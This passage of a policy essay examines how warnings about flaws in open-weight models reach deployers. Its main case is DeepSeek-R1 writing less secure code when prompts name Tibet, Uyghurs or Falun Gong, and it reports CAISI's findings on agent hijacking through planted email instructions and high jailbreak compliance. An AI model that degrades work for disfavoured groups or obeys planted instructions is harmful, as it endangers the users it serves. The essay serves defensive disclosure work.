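In its report, CrowdStrike does not mention telling DeepSeek before publication, receiving a reply from the company, or any corrected version of R1 or change to its Hugging Face page. The Washington Post asked DeepSeek for comment in September and had received no response when the story ran, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. DeepSeek therefore had the chance to respond two months before CrowdStrike published its full method.

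The usual reason for telling a developer first is to give it time to prepare a patch. That reason is weaker when no patch is possible, but early contact could still have let DeepSeek test its newer versions and the other distilled models, and put a warning on their pages.

Deployers had to come across the finding themselves. On 17 September, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents added an entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). Its AI-written summary names the groups but not the model version, so a reader could not tell which DeepSeek product to check.

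News and policy articles spread the finding further and made it less accurate. The technology site VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek "knew" and had "said nothing", although CrowdStrike had no evidence of this. VentureBeat also wrote that the website's security flaws disappeared in the neutral version, but CrowdStrike had found milder flaws there. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the triggers as politically sensitive "slogans" (FDD (2025)), but they were ordinary names of places and groups. A deployer that searched its prompts for slogans would have found none and concluded that it was safe.

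### Later tests of other models

The closest later test used a different Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. For *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), the security company Hirundo had the model build the same web service thousands of times, changing only the customer. It then attacked the running services with ready-made exploits, which is more convincing than asking a language model to assess the code. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Adding an instruction to write secure code did not remove the disadvantage.

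Hirundo also published an altered version of Qwen3-Coder that it says no longer has the gap. This is the closest thing to a patch for such a flaw, but Hirundo sells the method, and the altered weights are for one small Qwen model and do not fix R1.

Luria also cites the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. In CrowdStrike's tests, by contrast, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware. These findings make it more believable that a customer's name can affect code quality, but they do not confirm the figures for R1. They also mean that deployers cannot apply one model's list of triggers to another model.

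### Official evaluations as warnings

Governments also test models, and their findings can reach people who don't read security companies' blogs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It covered R1, a later version called R1-0528, and a newer model, V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the results may matter to application developers, that is, deployers.

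CAISI tested for different weaknesses than CrowdStrike did. One was agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, while the US models complied with 8%.

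The announcement names the version, the type of attack and the size of the difference, so anyone running such an agent could respond by taking away its access to email and passwords. But the announcement does not suggest doing this. It also quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates", and a deployer could easily take it for trade promotion. NIST also emailed its subscribers a bulletin with one sentence of findings, which reported that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That gives a busy reader little reason to click through.

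CAISI has since become faster. It published the DeepSeek results eight months after R1's release, while NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers hijacking and safeguards, came out 31 days after that model. But the evaluations don't all cover the same topics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers abilities, censorship and downloads, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only abilities and cost. A user who moved from R1 to V4 could not learn from the V4 evaluation whether the hijacking problem remained.

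A government can also order people to stop using a model. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the public saw it only 87 days later (EconoTimes, *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date*, 2026). An agency can comply only if it knows which of its products contain DeepSeek, which is often hard to find out. In a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies adapt and rename models without disclosing their origin.

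Official alerts can spread much faster than that. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities. Two days later WaterISAC, an information-sharing centre for water utilities, passed it on. The advisory was mainly for AI developers who want to protect their own models, and a utility could do little with it. A notice about insecure control software would be relevant to water utilities because they run industrial control systems.

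### What a usable notice would contain

A deployer needs to know whether the flaw affects its copy, how serious it is and what to do in the meantime. The table compares a draft notice about R1 with what CrowdStrike published.

| Field | Draft entry for DeepSeek-R1 | Did CrowdStrike's report supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters, January 2025. R1-0528: not known | Yes for R1; nothing on R1-0528 |
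| Known derivatives | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Other distilled or fine-tuned versions: not known | One model |
| Triggering conditions | System prompts that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong in coding tasks | Yes, with a full list of the wordings tested |
| Size of the effect | 27.2% of answers severely vulnerable in the published example, against 19% with a plain prompt | For one wording |
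| Confidence | Fairly high that some names matter; low for the size of the effect in any one setting. No repeat of the test on R1 | In part: the judge's accuracy, but no margins of error |
| Test to run | 50 of the deployer's own coding tasks, eight runs each, with and without the customer's details; compare the results of a security scan | Only general advice to test a model where it will be used |
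| Interim remedies | Leave customers' names and locations out of prompts; review all generated code; use another model for affected customers | No |
| Next update | A fixed date, even if there is nothing new to report by then | No |

CrowdStrike did best on the fields describing the flaw and worst on those for advice about what to do. This is understandable in a research report, which CrowdStrike said was meant to prompt further research. But a small software firm that read it would have learned that R1 was risky for some customers and would then have had to design its own experiment.

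The simplest remedy is for the deployer to delete the customer's location from the prompt, which takes little effort and rarely matters for a task such as writing a login page. This may not be enough for a coding assistant that also reads a project's files, since the same words may appear there, and nobody has published a test of whether they have the same effect in files. Blocking every request that contains the words would be a poor remedy, because it would cut off the Tibetan and Uyghur customers whom the notice is meant to protect. Telling the model to write secure code is not a safe substitute either, since it failed with Qwen3-Coder.

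Reviewing all generated code is the more thorough remedy, and deployers needed to do it already. In the example of 1,000 tasks, a review that looked only for the effect of the trigger words would cover 82 of the vulnerable answers. The other 190 would occur with any customer. For most deployers the notice isn't worth sending, but they can discard it in a few seconds after reading the triggering conditions. A developer working for a Uyghur organisation, whose members may have good reason to fear hackers, would want to know about the flaw.

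Deployers also have a hard time showing that they have fixed a statistical flaw. Unlike a mechanic who replaces a faulty airbag, a deployer that changes its prompts can show only that the rate of vulnerable answers has fallen, and it needs several hundred answers to do so. Changing the prompts, or even replacing R1, also doesn't repair the code that R1 has already written. Customers who have never heard of R1 may be running that code, so the notice should also ask deployers to check their past work and tell the customers who received it.

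## Hugging Face: whom a model hub can reach

DeepSeek published R1 on Hugging Face, so a notice about the model's insecure code could go out through the same site. Everyone who uploads a derivative there has an account, and many deployers load models with Hugging Face's own software, which usually contacts the site each time it loads one. But Hugging Face built its tools for sharing models, so a developer who wants to warn past downloaders has to use features meant for other purposes, and most of these reach only a small part of the audience.

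### Who downloaded the model

Anyone can download an ordinary public model from Hugging Face without logging in, and the download figures that the site lets publishers export are only daily totals. A developer who wants names has to turn on "gating", which is off by default. Users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address before they can get the files, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The site lets them in at once unless the developer chooses to approve each request by hand. Either way, the developer can download a list with each person's name, email address and time of request.

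A gated model's list of access requests is the best source of addresses on the hub, but it is a poor guide to who runs the model. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so a developer's only contact at a company may be an engineer who has since left. Automated build systems can read a gated model through one user's permission, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). The cloud company Exoscale likewise imports a gated model with a single user's access key, then runs its own stored copy. The developer sees one name, however many customers the resulting product has. The developer also can't tell from the list whether someone is a student who tried the model for an afternoon or works at a hospital that uses it every day.

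Developers could fix part of this themselves by adding questions to the request form. Hugging Face's example asks for a company name and country. A developer could also ask for the address of the company's security team and promise to use it only for warnings.

By October 2026, Hugging Face had added a way to "reset" a user's access. The user can no longer download the model, receives an email giving a reason of up to 200 characters, and must accept the terms and apply again to regain access. The email arrives even if the user has stored the weights elsewhere. A warning about R1 would fit, at 148 characters: "R1 writes insecure code more often when a prompt names Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Remove such names and recheck old code. More on the model page."

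A reset comes with an explanation, which the broken downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not. But it also stops any service that downloads the model each time it starts, until somebody fills in the form again in a browser. This would be out of proportion for a flaw like R1's, which affects few deployers. The developer already has the email addresses and can send a message of any length, so a reset makes sense only when the flaw is serious enough to justify interrupting people's work.

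### What visitors and watchers see

Every model can have a model card, which the developer can edit at any time, so the easiest warning is a paragraph at the top of the card. The developer can also fill in a field called `new_version` on the old model's card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the old page then shows a banner linking to the replacement, or to the latest version if the replacement has a successor too. Visitors learn from the banner that a newer model exists, but not that the old one is dangerous. A deployer whose product works would have little reason to switch, as with Runway's "planned deprecation".

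The banner also depends on the model's owner. Hugging Face employees have sometimes proposed adding it. One owner accepted davanstrien's proposal in *add metadata for new version*, but victor's similar proposal in *Point to newer version* was still waiting for approval in December 2024.

When an uploader tags a model as not suitable for all audiences, Hugging Face already makes visitors click past a notice before they can read the model card. The same design would work for warning of a serious flaw, but it would reach only people who open the page, and a deployer has little reason to return there once the model is running.

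Email notifications can reach users who don't return to a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, users can "watch" an account, and by default they get an email whenever someone starts a discussion or adds a comment on one of its models. New files are not among the listed triggers, so a developer who replaces flawed weights also needs to start a discussion or post a comment to alert the watchers who have left email on.

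Few deployers may want to watch a busy account, because they would receive every comment on every model it publishes. In the feedback thread started by victor (2022), in *[FEEDBACK] Notifications*, one user asked for emails about newly released models and "nothing else". Users still could not watch a single model in March 2026, but Hugging Face had made this possible by September. That should make watching more bearable for a company that uses one Gemma model and has no interest in Google's other models.

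A deployer can also set up a webhook, which automatically sends a message from the site to a program the deployer chooses. Webhooks do cover changes to a model's files, according to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*. They are the most reliable of these signals, but they help only deployers who set one up before there was a problem.

Outsiders can use the discussion area too. When someone reports a model for an ethical or legal problem, the site opens a public discussion about it, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. CrowdStrike could have reached the people watching DeepSeek's account this way without DeepSeek's help. But a public post is a bad choice for a flaw that attackers could exploit before deployers have a remedy. Anyone can post, so readers may also have trouble telling a sound report from a mistaken one.

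The site itself warns users about only one danger, malware. It scans every file each time an uploader changes something and shows a message on the page if a file is unsafe, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Security companies add their own scans. One of them, Protect AI, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025). Some of these are probably false alarms, since code inside a weights file is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

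These scanners look for harmful code hidden in the files. R1's files contain no such code, so the scanners would not detect the problem with its answers.

A developer can delete a model's page, and Hugging Face can remove or disable content that breaks its rules, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. Deleting the page also removes the model card, which is stored in the same repository as the weights, so visitors lose the one place they would look for an explanation. It is better to take down the weights and leave the card up, with the reason for the removal and the suggested replacement. The developer would also have to erase the weights from the repository's history, because the site keeps earlier versions of files available.

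### What happens when the developer changes the files

Suppose the developer uploads corrected weights to the same page. The site records each change as a new revision and gives it an identifying code, the commit hash. A program that requests the model by name gets the latest revision by default, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Even if the program already has a complete copy on disk, Hugging Face's software checks the site for a newer one at each load, as Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains. If there is one, the software downloads the changed files without the deployer having to do anything, and keeps the old ones in the local store, or cache, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*.

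There are several ways for the corrected weights not to arrive:

- A service that is already running keeps the old weights in memory until someone restarts it.
- If the site takes more than ten seconds to answer, the software uses the files in the cache.
- A deployer can switch the software to offline mode, which skips the check and makes loading faster.
- A deployer can pin a revision by writing its commit hash into the program. The software then goes straight to the stored files for that revision, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*.
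- A company may keep its own in-house store of models. Programs that use Pulp, software for running such a store, can go on loading a model when Hugging Face is unavailable.
- A program that loads a mirror copy from another account gets that account's files, which the developer cannot change.

Pinning a revision protects a product from untested changes in behaviour and from an attacker who takes over the developer's account and swaps the files. The most careful deployers are therefore among the least likely to receive a correction automatically. They are probably also the most likely to read a warning and act on it, so a developer should tell people which revisions have the flaw rather than rely on uploading the new weights.

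Silent correction has another drawback even where it works. A software firm whose copy of R1 improved overnight would not know to check the code R1 had written in the previous months.

There is little evidence on how often deployers replace a flawed model when the replacement isn't automatic. The cases of the flagged sentiment classifier and Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that few do so quickly, but nobody knows how many of those deployers had been warned.

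Developers could collect better evidence with little effort by putting the corrected model on its own page and comparing its daily downloads with the old model's before and after each warning. The comparison would miss everyone who works from a cached copy, and automated systems would inflate both counts. Still, a sudden drop in the old model's downloads in the week of a warning email would be a good sign that the email had worked.

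### A base model, a compressed copy and a product

Suppose a developer releases a base model on a gated page. A hobbyist compresses it to run on laptops and uploads the result, naming the original as its parent. A software company fine-tunes the original to draft letters for medical clinics and runs the resulting tool on its own servers. A year later, the developer discovers that the base model sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine. The table shows whom each of the developer's possible signals would reach.

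| Signal | Users of the base model | Users of the compressed copy | Clinics using the letter tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights on the same page | Programs that load the latest revision get them at the next start | Nothing changes until the hobbyist compresses the new weights | Nothing changes until the company repeats its fine-tuning |
| Warning on the model card | Those who return to the page see it | They see the hobbyist's card, with a link to the original | They have no model page to look at |
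| New discussion about the flaw | Watchers get an email | Only the hobbyist might be watching | Only the company might be watching |
| Email to everyone who requested access | It arrives if the address still works | It reaches the hobbyist | It reaches the engineer who made the request |
| Malware scan | Shows nothing | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| Deleted page | Programs that download at each start fail | The copy keeps working | The tool keeps working |

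None of the signals is likely to reach the clinics or the users of the compressed copy directly, so the developer has to rely on the engineer and the hobbyist to pass the warning on. If the company corrects the model on its servers, every clinic gets the correction at once. The hobbyist has no list of users unless the compressed copy is gated too, but can replace the files and put a warning on the card. Some laptop users will then get the corrected version automatically, and others will keep the old file for years.

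A warning passed along a longer chain of derived models misses more people. If half of the uploaders at each step pass it on, it reaches only an eighth of the models three steps away from the original.

### Tracing derivatives and copies

The developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. The hobbyist in the example helped by filling in the `base_model` field, which Hugging Face uses to sort derivatives into fine-tuned models, compressed versions, merges and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour). Anyone can therefore look up all the declared derivatives of a model.

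A developer could go through this list and start a discussion on each page. By default, members of an organisation get an email about new discussions on its models, so the developer can reach them without a gate. This is probably the site's most useful existing channel, because one uploader may be able to correct a model for thousands of users. Posting on every page would be less practical for Gemma, which has more than 100,000 variants. It would look like spam, so Google would do better to start with the most popular variants or ask Hugging Face to send the notice.

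The list is also far from complete, because uploaders don't have to name a parent model. Casper and colleagues describe tracing where models come from and where they spread as one of the open technical problems of open-weight AI.

Comparing weights can find some of the undeclared derivatives. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight slightly, so a derivative's weights resemble its parent's, while the weights of separately trained models have little in common. Bin Adil and Aamir's program relies on this resemblance. But the method needs the weight files, so it cannot identify the model behind a company's chatbot, and it misses distilled models.

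Another approach is to ask two models the same questions and compare their answers. This works through a product's ordinary interface and may detect distilled models, but the evidence is weaker, since models trained on similar text often give similar answers. When the aim is to send a warning, testing for the flaw itself may be simpler. If a model recommends the same dangerous doses, its owner needs the warning whether or not the model descends from the flawed one.

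Unchanged copies are much easier to identify. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Hugging Face's software names large files in the cache by this hash. If a warning gave the hashes of the flawed files, a deployer could check its own copy within minutes, even if somebody had renamed the model. But the hash no longer matches once anyone compresses or fine-tunes the model, or changes a single weight.

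People can find copies of a model even after the copies have been renamed, as happened with models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face in 2025. 404 Media reported that the uploaders gave more than 5,000 image models of real people names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Some uploaders used software that moved models in batches. They also built a separate website where people could enter a model's old name, old Civitai link or hash and get links to the copies.

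404 Media's reporter found the copies by using the same website. Wagner and Cetinić had supplied a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted, with their names, former links and hashes. An outsider with the hashes could find thousands of these models again, even though the new pages had different owners and names and no visible connection to the old ones. Anyone who had relied on Civitai's pages to warn the models' users would have lost contact with them.

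Hugging Face already scans every file after each upload, and it could also check the file's hash against a list of models with known flaws. If the hash matched, the site could put a warning on the page, whatever the uploader called the model. Uploaders could avoid the warning by changing one weight, but most people who upload an exact copy have no reason to hide it. The site would need rules about who can add a model to the list, because a company might otherwise use it to discredit a competitor's product.

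### Should everyone have to register?

Hugging Face could go further and require registration for every download, much as makers of child car seats ask buyers to send in a card so that the maker can tell them about recalls. If registration let the sender in the earlier illustration identify four in ten deployers instead of one in ten, and nothing else changed, the share of deployments fixed would rise from about 6% to about 24%.

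Compulsory registration would reduce users' privacy. Under the present gating system, the names go to the developer, so every developer would have a list of the people who study its models. A Tibetan activist who wants to test R1 may not want to give a Chinese company a name and an email address. Developers could also use the list against critics, because they can block any user from a gated model at any time without notice. Outsiders discovered the flaw in R1, and researchers would find fewer flaws if they needed permission from the company they were investigating.

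Gating can also shut people out by mistake. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an applicant for one of Meta's models described a 3D graphics project with no military or surveillance use. Meta had rejected the first request, and the site doesn't let a rejected user submit a corrected one. This problem comes from approving requests by hand. A site that only collected addresses could avoid it by letting everyone in.

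Evasion is harder to prevent, because people can register with a throwaway address and one registered user can upload a copy for everyone else, as the Civitai users did. Those who deliberately hide would probably ignore a warning anyway. The greater danger is that ordinary deployers will choose an ungated copy to avoid filling in a form. Their programs would then load the files from someone else's page, and the developer would lose both the deployers' addresses and the chance to correct their weights automatically.

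For most models, the uncertain gain from compulsory registration would not justify its drawbacks. Requiring it is easier to justify for a powerful model that companies are likely to build into medical or security products, and whose developer intends to keep in touch with them. For the rest, Hugging Face could offer a checkbox at download labelled "Email me if someone finds a serious flaw in this model." It could keep the addresses to itself and forward the developer's warnings, as it already forwards the reason for a reset. An activist testing R1 could then receive a warning without DeepSeek learning who had asked for it.

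## AI flaw reporting systems: who receives the report

Hugging Face can forward a warning only if somebody writes one. Usually the person who found the flaw must first decide whether to tell the developer, the public or an intermediary organisation. For about 30 years, software companies and security researchers have used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public. AI researchers have borrowed this practice, but it is meant for flaws that will be fixed, and a flaw in an open-weight model may not be.

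### How the routine works in software

A researcher who finds a security hole in a program reports it to the company that makes the program. The company confirms the hole and writes a patch while the researcher keeps quiet, often for 90 days. Once the patch is out, the researcher publishes the details. If the researcher published earlier, attackers would learn about the hole before users could close it.

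The security hole also gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Software makers, researchers and other organisations that join the programme can assign these numbers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*.

A good record lets users check whether they are affected. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from a Luxembourg computer-security centre, reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab. Attackers could read private content through prompt injection, planting text that a language model mistakes for instructions. The record lists the affected versions as every one from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5, and some later ones. A company running version 17.5 can see that it has the flaw and that upgrading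 to 17.6.5 will fix it. Software can make the same comparison automatically.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

It can be hard to find anyone who will accept a report about an AI model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies that covered the theft of a model through repeated queries, 90% accepted reports of it. But only 45% accepted reports of harmful output, 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and 17% accepted reports of false statements. A report that Gemma invents criminal accusations would therefore belong to the category that companies are least likely to accept.

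The developer then has to confirm the flaw, which is harder than confirming a security hole in ordinary software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. People expect it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email doesn't help much, but a report of a reliable way to get past the filter is worth acting on. R1's insecure code is also a statistical flaw.

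After confirming a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can use the waiting period before publication much as a software company would. Cattell and colleagues recount that when researchers discovered a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, they told OpenAI privately and published 90 days later. In that time, OpenAI could change ChatGPT on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model could spend the 90 days retraining it, but every existing copy would still have the flaw on the day of publication. If the retraining did not work, the developer would also have no fixed version to release.

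### Publish now or wait?

Waiting to publish a flaw can be useful even without a patch. OpenAI (2025), in its policy on CVE identifiers, asks researchers to keep a flaw private until there is "a solution or sufficient mitigation". For an open-weight model, the mitigation might be a filter that deployers put in front of the model. The developer could also use the time to contact companies that host the model for others.

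The case for publishing is that deployers can act on the information even if the developer cannot, by restricting a use or switching to another model. Cattell and colleagues similarly argue that if a supposedly unbiased model turns out to be biased against a group nobody had tested, its users and the affected group need to know so that they can adapt. If no patch is coming, secrecy also has no natural end, and a developer that wants to avoid bad publicity could ask researchers to wait indefinitely.

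Publication may nevertheless help attackers more than deployers. Let q be the chance that attackers would learn of the flaw without publication, and s the share of deployments that protect themselves because of it. Suppose that once the flaw is public, attackers are certain to know about it. The expected share of deployments open to attack is then q if the finder stays silent and 1 − s if the finder publishes, so publishing reduces the danger only if

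s > 1 − q

In the earlier illustration, a sender who could identify one deployer in ten got about 6% of deployments fixed. At that rate, publishing the flaw makes deployers safer only if there is more than a 94% chance that attackers would have found it anyway. If the warning got 53% of deployments fixed, the threshold would be 47%. The model is crude, since attackers do not go after every deployment and some deployers react sooner than others, but it shows that whether to publish depends heavily on how good the warning channels are. The chance that attackers know about the flaw rises with time, so even a justified delay should have a final date.

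This calculation applies only to flaws that someone has to exploit. R1 writes insecure code for a Tibetan customer whether or not an attacker knows about the trigger words. CrowdStrike was probably right to publish the flaw. Publication might encourage hackers to look for weak websites made for such customers, but without it the developers of those websites would have no reason to check them.

Keeping a jailbreak secret does little to stop people from misusing their own copy of a model, since they can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards.

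Delaying publication is most justified when a flaw lets a stranger attack somebody else's deployment, such as a reliable way to hijack an AI agent through an email. Attackers can refine the method on a downloaded copy of the model without being detected. Deployers need to know the triggering text to filter it, so a vague announcement would not protect them, but publishing the text would also give attackers what they need. A reasonable compromise is to tell the hosting companies and the makers of the most popular derivative models first, help them install a filter, and publish on a fixed date whether or not corrected weights exist.

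### Do models get CVE identifiers?

In practice, CVE identifiers cover software, including software that contains AI, but not model behavior. GitLab's prompt-injection vulnerability got one because the flaw was in GitLab's software, which had version numbers and an upgrade that fixed it.

The CVE programme has found it difficult to decide which AI cases deserve an identifier. In January 2025 its working group on AI reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey asking members this question (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing AI products. The group told the programme's board that most problems arise in the applications that use models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

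The following month, OpenAI adopted a policy of assigning CVE identifiers to security holes in software it distributes, even when users have to act to close them. The policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements and other model behaviour. OpenAI also distributes the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so a behavioural flaw in that model would get no identifier under this policy, even if deployers had to fix it on their own machines.

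NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If an attacker steals data by typing commands into a badly written web form, the fault is in the form, because the database only did what it was designed to do. Similarly, an application should control who can query a model and check its output. NVIDIA also argues that most attacks work on all models, so an identifier for one model would give its users no useful information. It allows one possible exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour.

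This argument works well for general weaknesses such as inventing facts. It is less convincing for R1, because the trigger words are specific to certain models and a deployer who knows them can remove them from its prompts. NVIDIA could fairly reply that CVE's definition requires a breach of R1's own security, which this flaw does not cause, and that nobody poisoned R1 on purpose. But a deployer can use a warning about accidental behaviour just as well as one about sabotage.

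The boundary has not always been so firm. Cattell and colleagues describe a 2019 CVE identifier for a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter. Attackers could use the scores the filter gave to messages to build a copy of its model. Proofpoint could fix this by changing its product to reveal less information, without replacing the model. When researchers found a way around Cylance's malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a public warning, but the flaw did not get a CVE identifier.

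Many companies use tools that compare CVE records with a list of their software, but these tools have no record to match for R1's behaviour. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) called for a separate global database because the existing ones do not account for flaws that emerge from a model's behaviour or training data. The closest thing to this is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which is run by volunteers and researchers and gives entries its own identifiers. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023.

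### A catalogue for flaws in models

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Common Flaws and Exposures, a counterpart to the CVE catalogue, as part of a process they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so the developer first has to write a model card that says what the model is for and what it cannot do.

A user who finds a possible flaw submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the model card. The developer checks whether the samples support the report and whether the problem falls within the card's scope. It can reject the report or ask for more data. The user can then appeal to an independent panel, which can look at confidential data and overrule the developer's decision.

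The panel would be useful for statistical flaws, because a developer can always say that the reporter picked unusually bad examples. In R1's case, the panel could have asked DeepSeek for results on a larger set of prompts. A version of the process had a public trial at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, where participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical evidence, and a panel settled disputes.

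The process is weak because it depends so much on the developer's own model card. Cattell and colleagues let developers list flaws as out of scope if they have no ability or intention to fix them within a year. This stops people from repeatedly reporting the same unfixed flaw, but flaws without a fix are the ones deployers most need to hear about. They also note that the card for one of Mistral's base models was too sparse for the process to work. A developer could reduce the number of valid complaints by promising less. To partially address this, they propose that once many people use a model for some purpose, that purpose should be in scope even if the developer never mentioned it.

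The system would also keep the samples from each accepted report and run them again on later versions, in case the flaw returned. This could help deployers directly, because the maker of a fine-tuned model could run the same samples to see whether its version had inherited the flaw. Cattell and colleagues designed the tests for developers, so someone would still have to share them with the makers of derivatives, leaving out any samples that worked as ready-made attacks.

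### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a common form for flaw reports in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public incident databases, and systems run by security bodies such as CERT and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and had security researchers try early versions of the form on real flaws they had found.

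Only three of the 12 existing systems let people report anonymously. Nine had some way of making reports public, and eight shared reports with other organisations or coordinated with them. OpenAI's form for security bugs had seven fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Anyone who found a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in a separate form for each, and there was little sign that developers passed reports to their competitors.

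Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace those separate forms with one. A reporter goes through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine whether the form treats the case as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. The reporter then gives contact details, names the affected system, describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence and instructions for reproducing it. Only six fields are compulsory, but the reporter can fill in up to 30. In the last step, the reporter downloads the finished report or has FLARE-AI send it to chosen developers, security agencies and databases. The program suggests recipients based on the earlier answers and writes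 the report in a format that other software can read.

If the person answers "yes" to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because in many places possessing child abuse images is a crime, even as evidence. This is sensible, but it means that a report about such images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have gone to child-protection bodies instead of through FLARE-AI to Runway.

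CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face and several large developers helped to design FLARE-AI. It should save researchers a lot of work, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. None of the seven AI developers they consulted was Chinese, so it is unclear how well the system would work for a flaw in R1 or Qwen. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not keep reports on its own servers. Every organisation that receives a report still has a copy to protect.

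### From the report to the deployer

Existing systems for reporting AI flaws mostly send reports to developers, coordinators and databases rather than to users. DeepSeek, CERT and an incident database might all have received CrowdStrike's findings about R1 on the same day if CrowdStrike had submitted them through FLARE-AI. But a software firm using R1 for a Uyghur customer would have heard nothing unless one of the recipients published a warning and the firm happened to see it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

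An earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025), begins to describe how flaw reports could be sent out to the organisations they concern. According to the summary in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), a coordination centre would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

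These example subscribers are a developer and a public authority, but a deployer could also subscribe. A company that uses Llama 3.3 would then hear about flaws in that model without following every security blog or giving Meta its address. Identifying deployers is the weakest step between finding a flaw and fixing it, and subscriptions would improve this step because deployers would identify themselves.

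A tag works only if people know which one applies to them. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component with the products that contain it (CVE Program, 2026). The problem is worse for models. CrowdStrike also found R1's flaw in a distilled model built on Llama 3.3, but a company that subscribed to "Llama 3.3" would miss a warning tagged only "DeepSeek-R1". The centre would need to tag every model known to be affected and list the file hashes.

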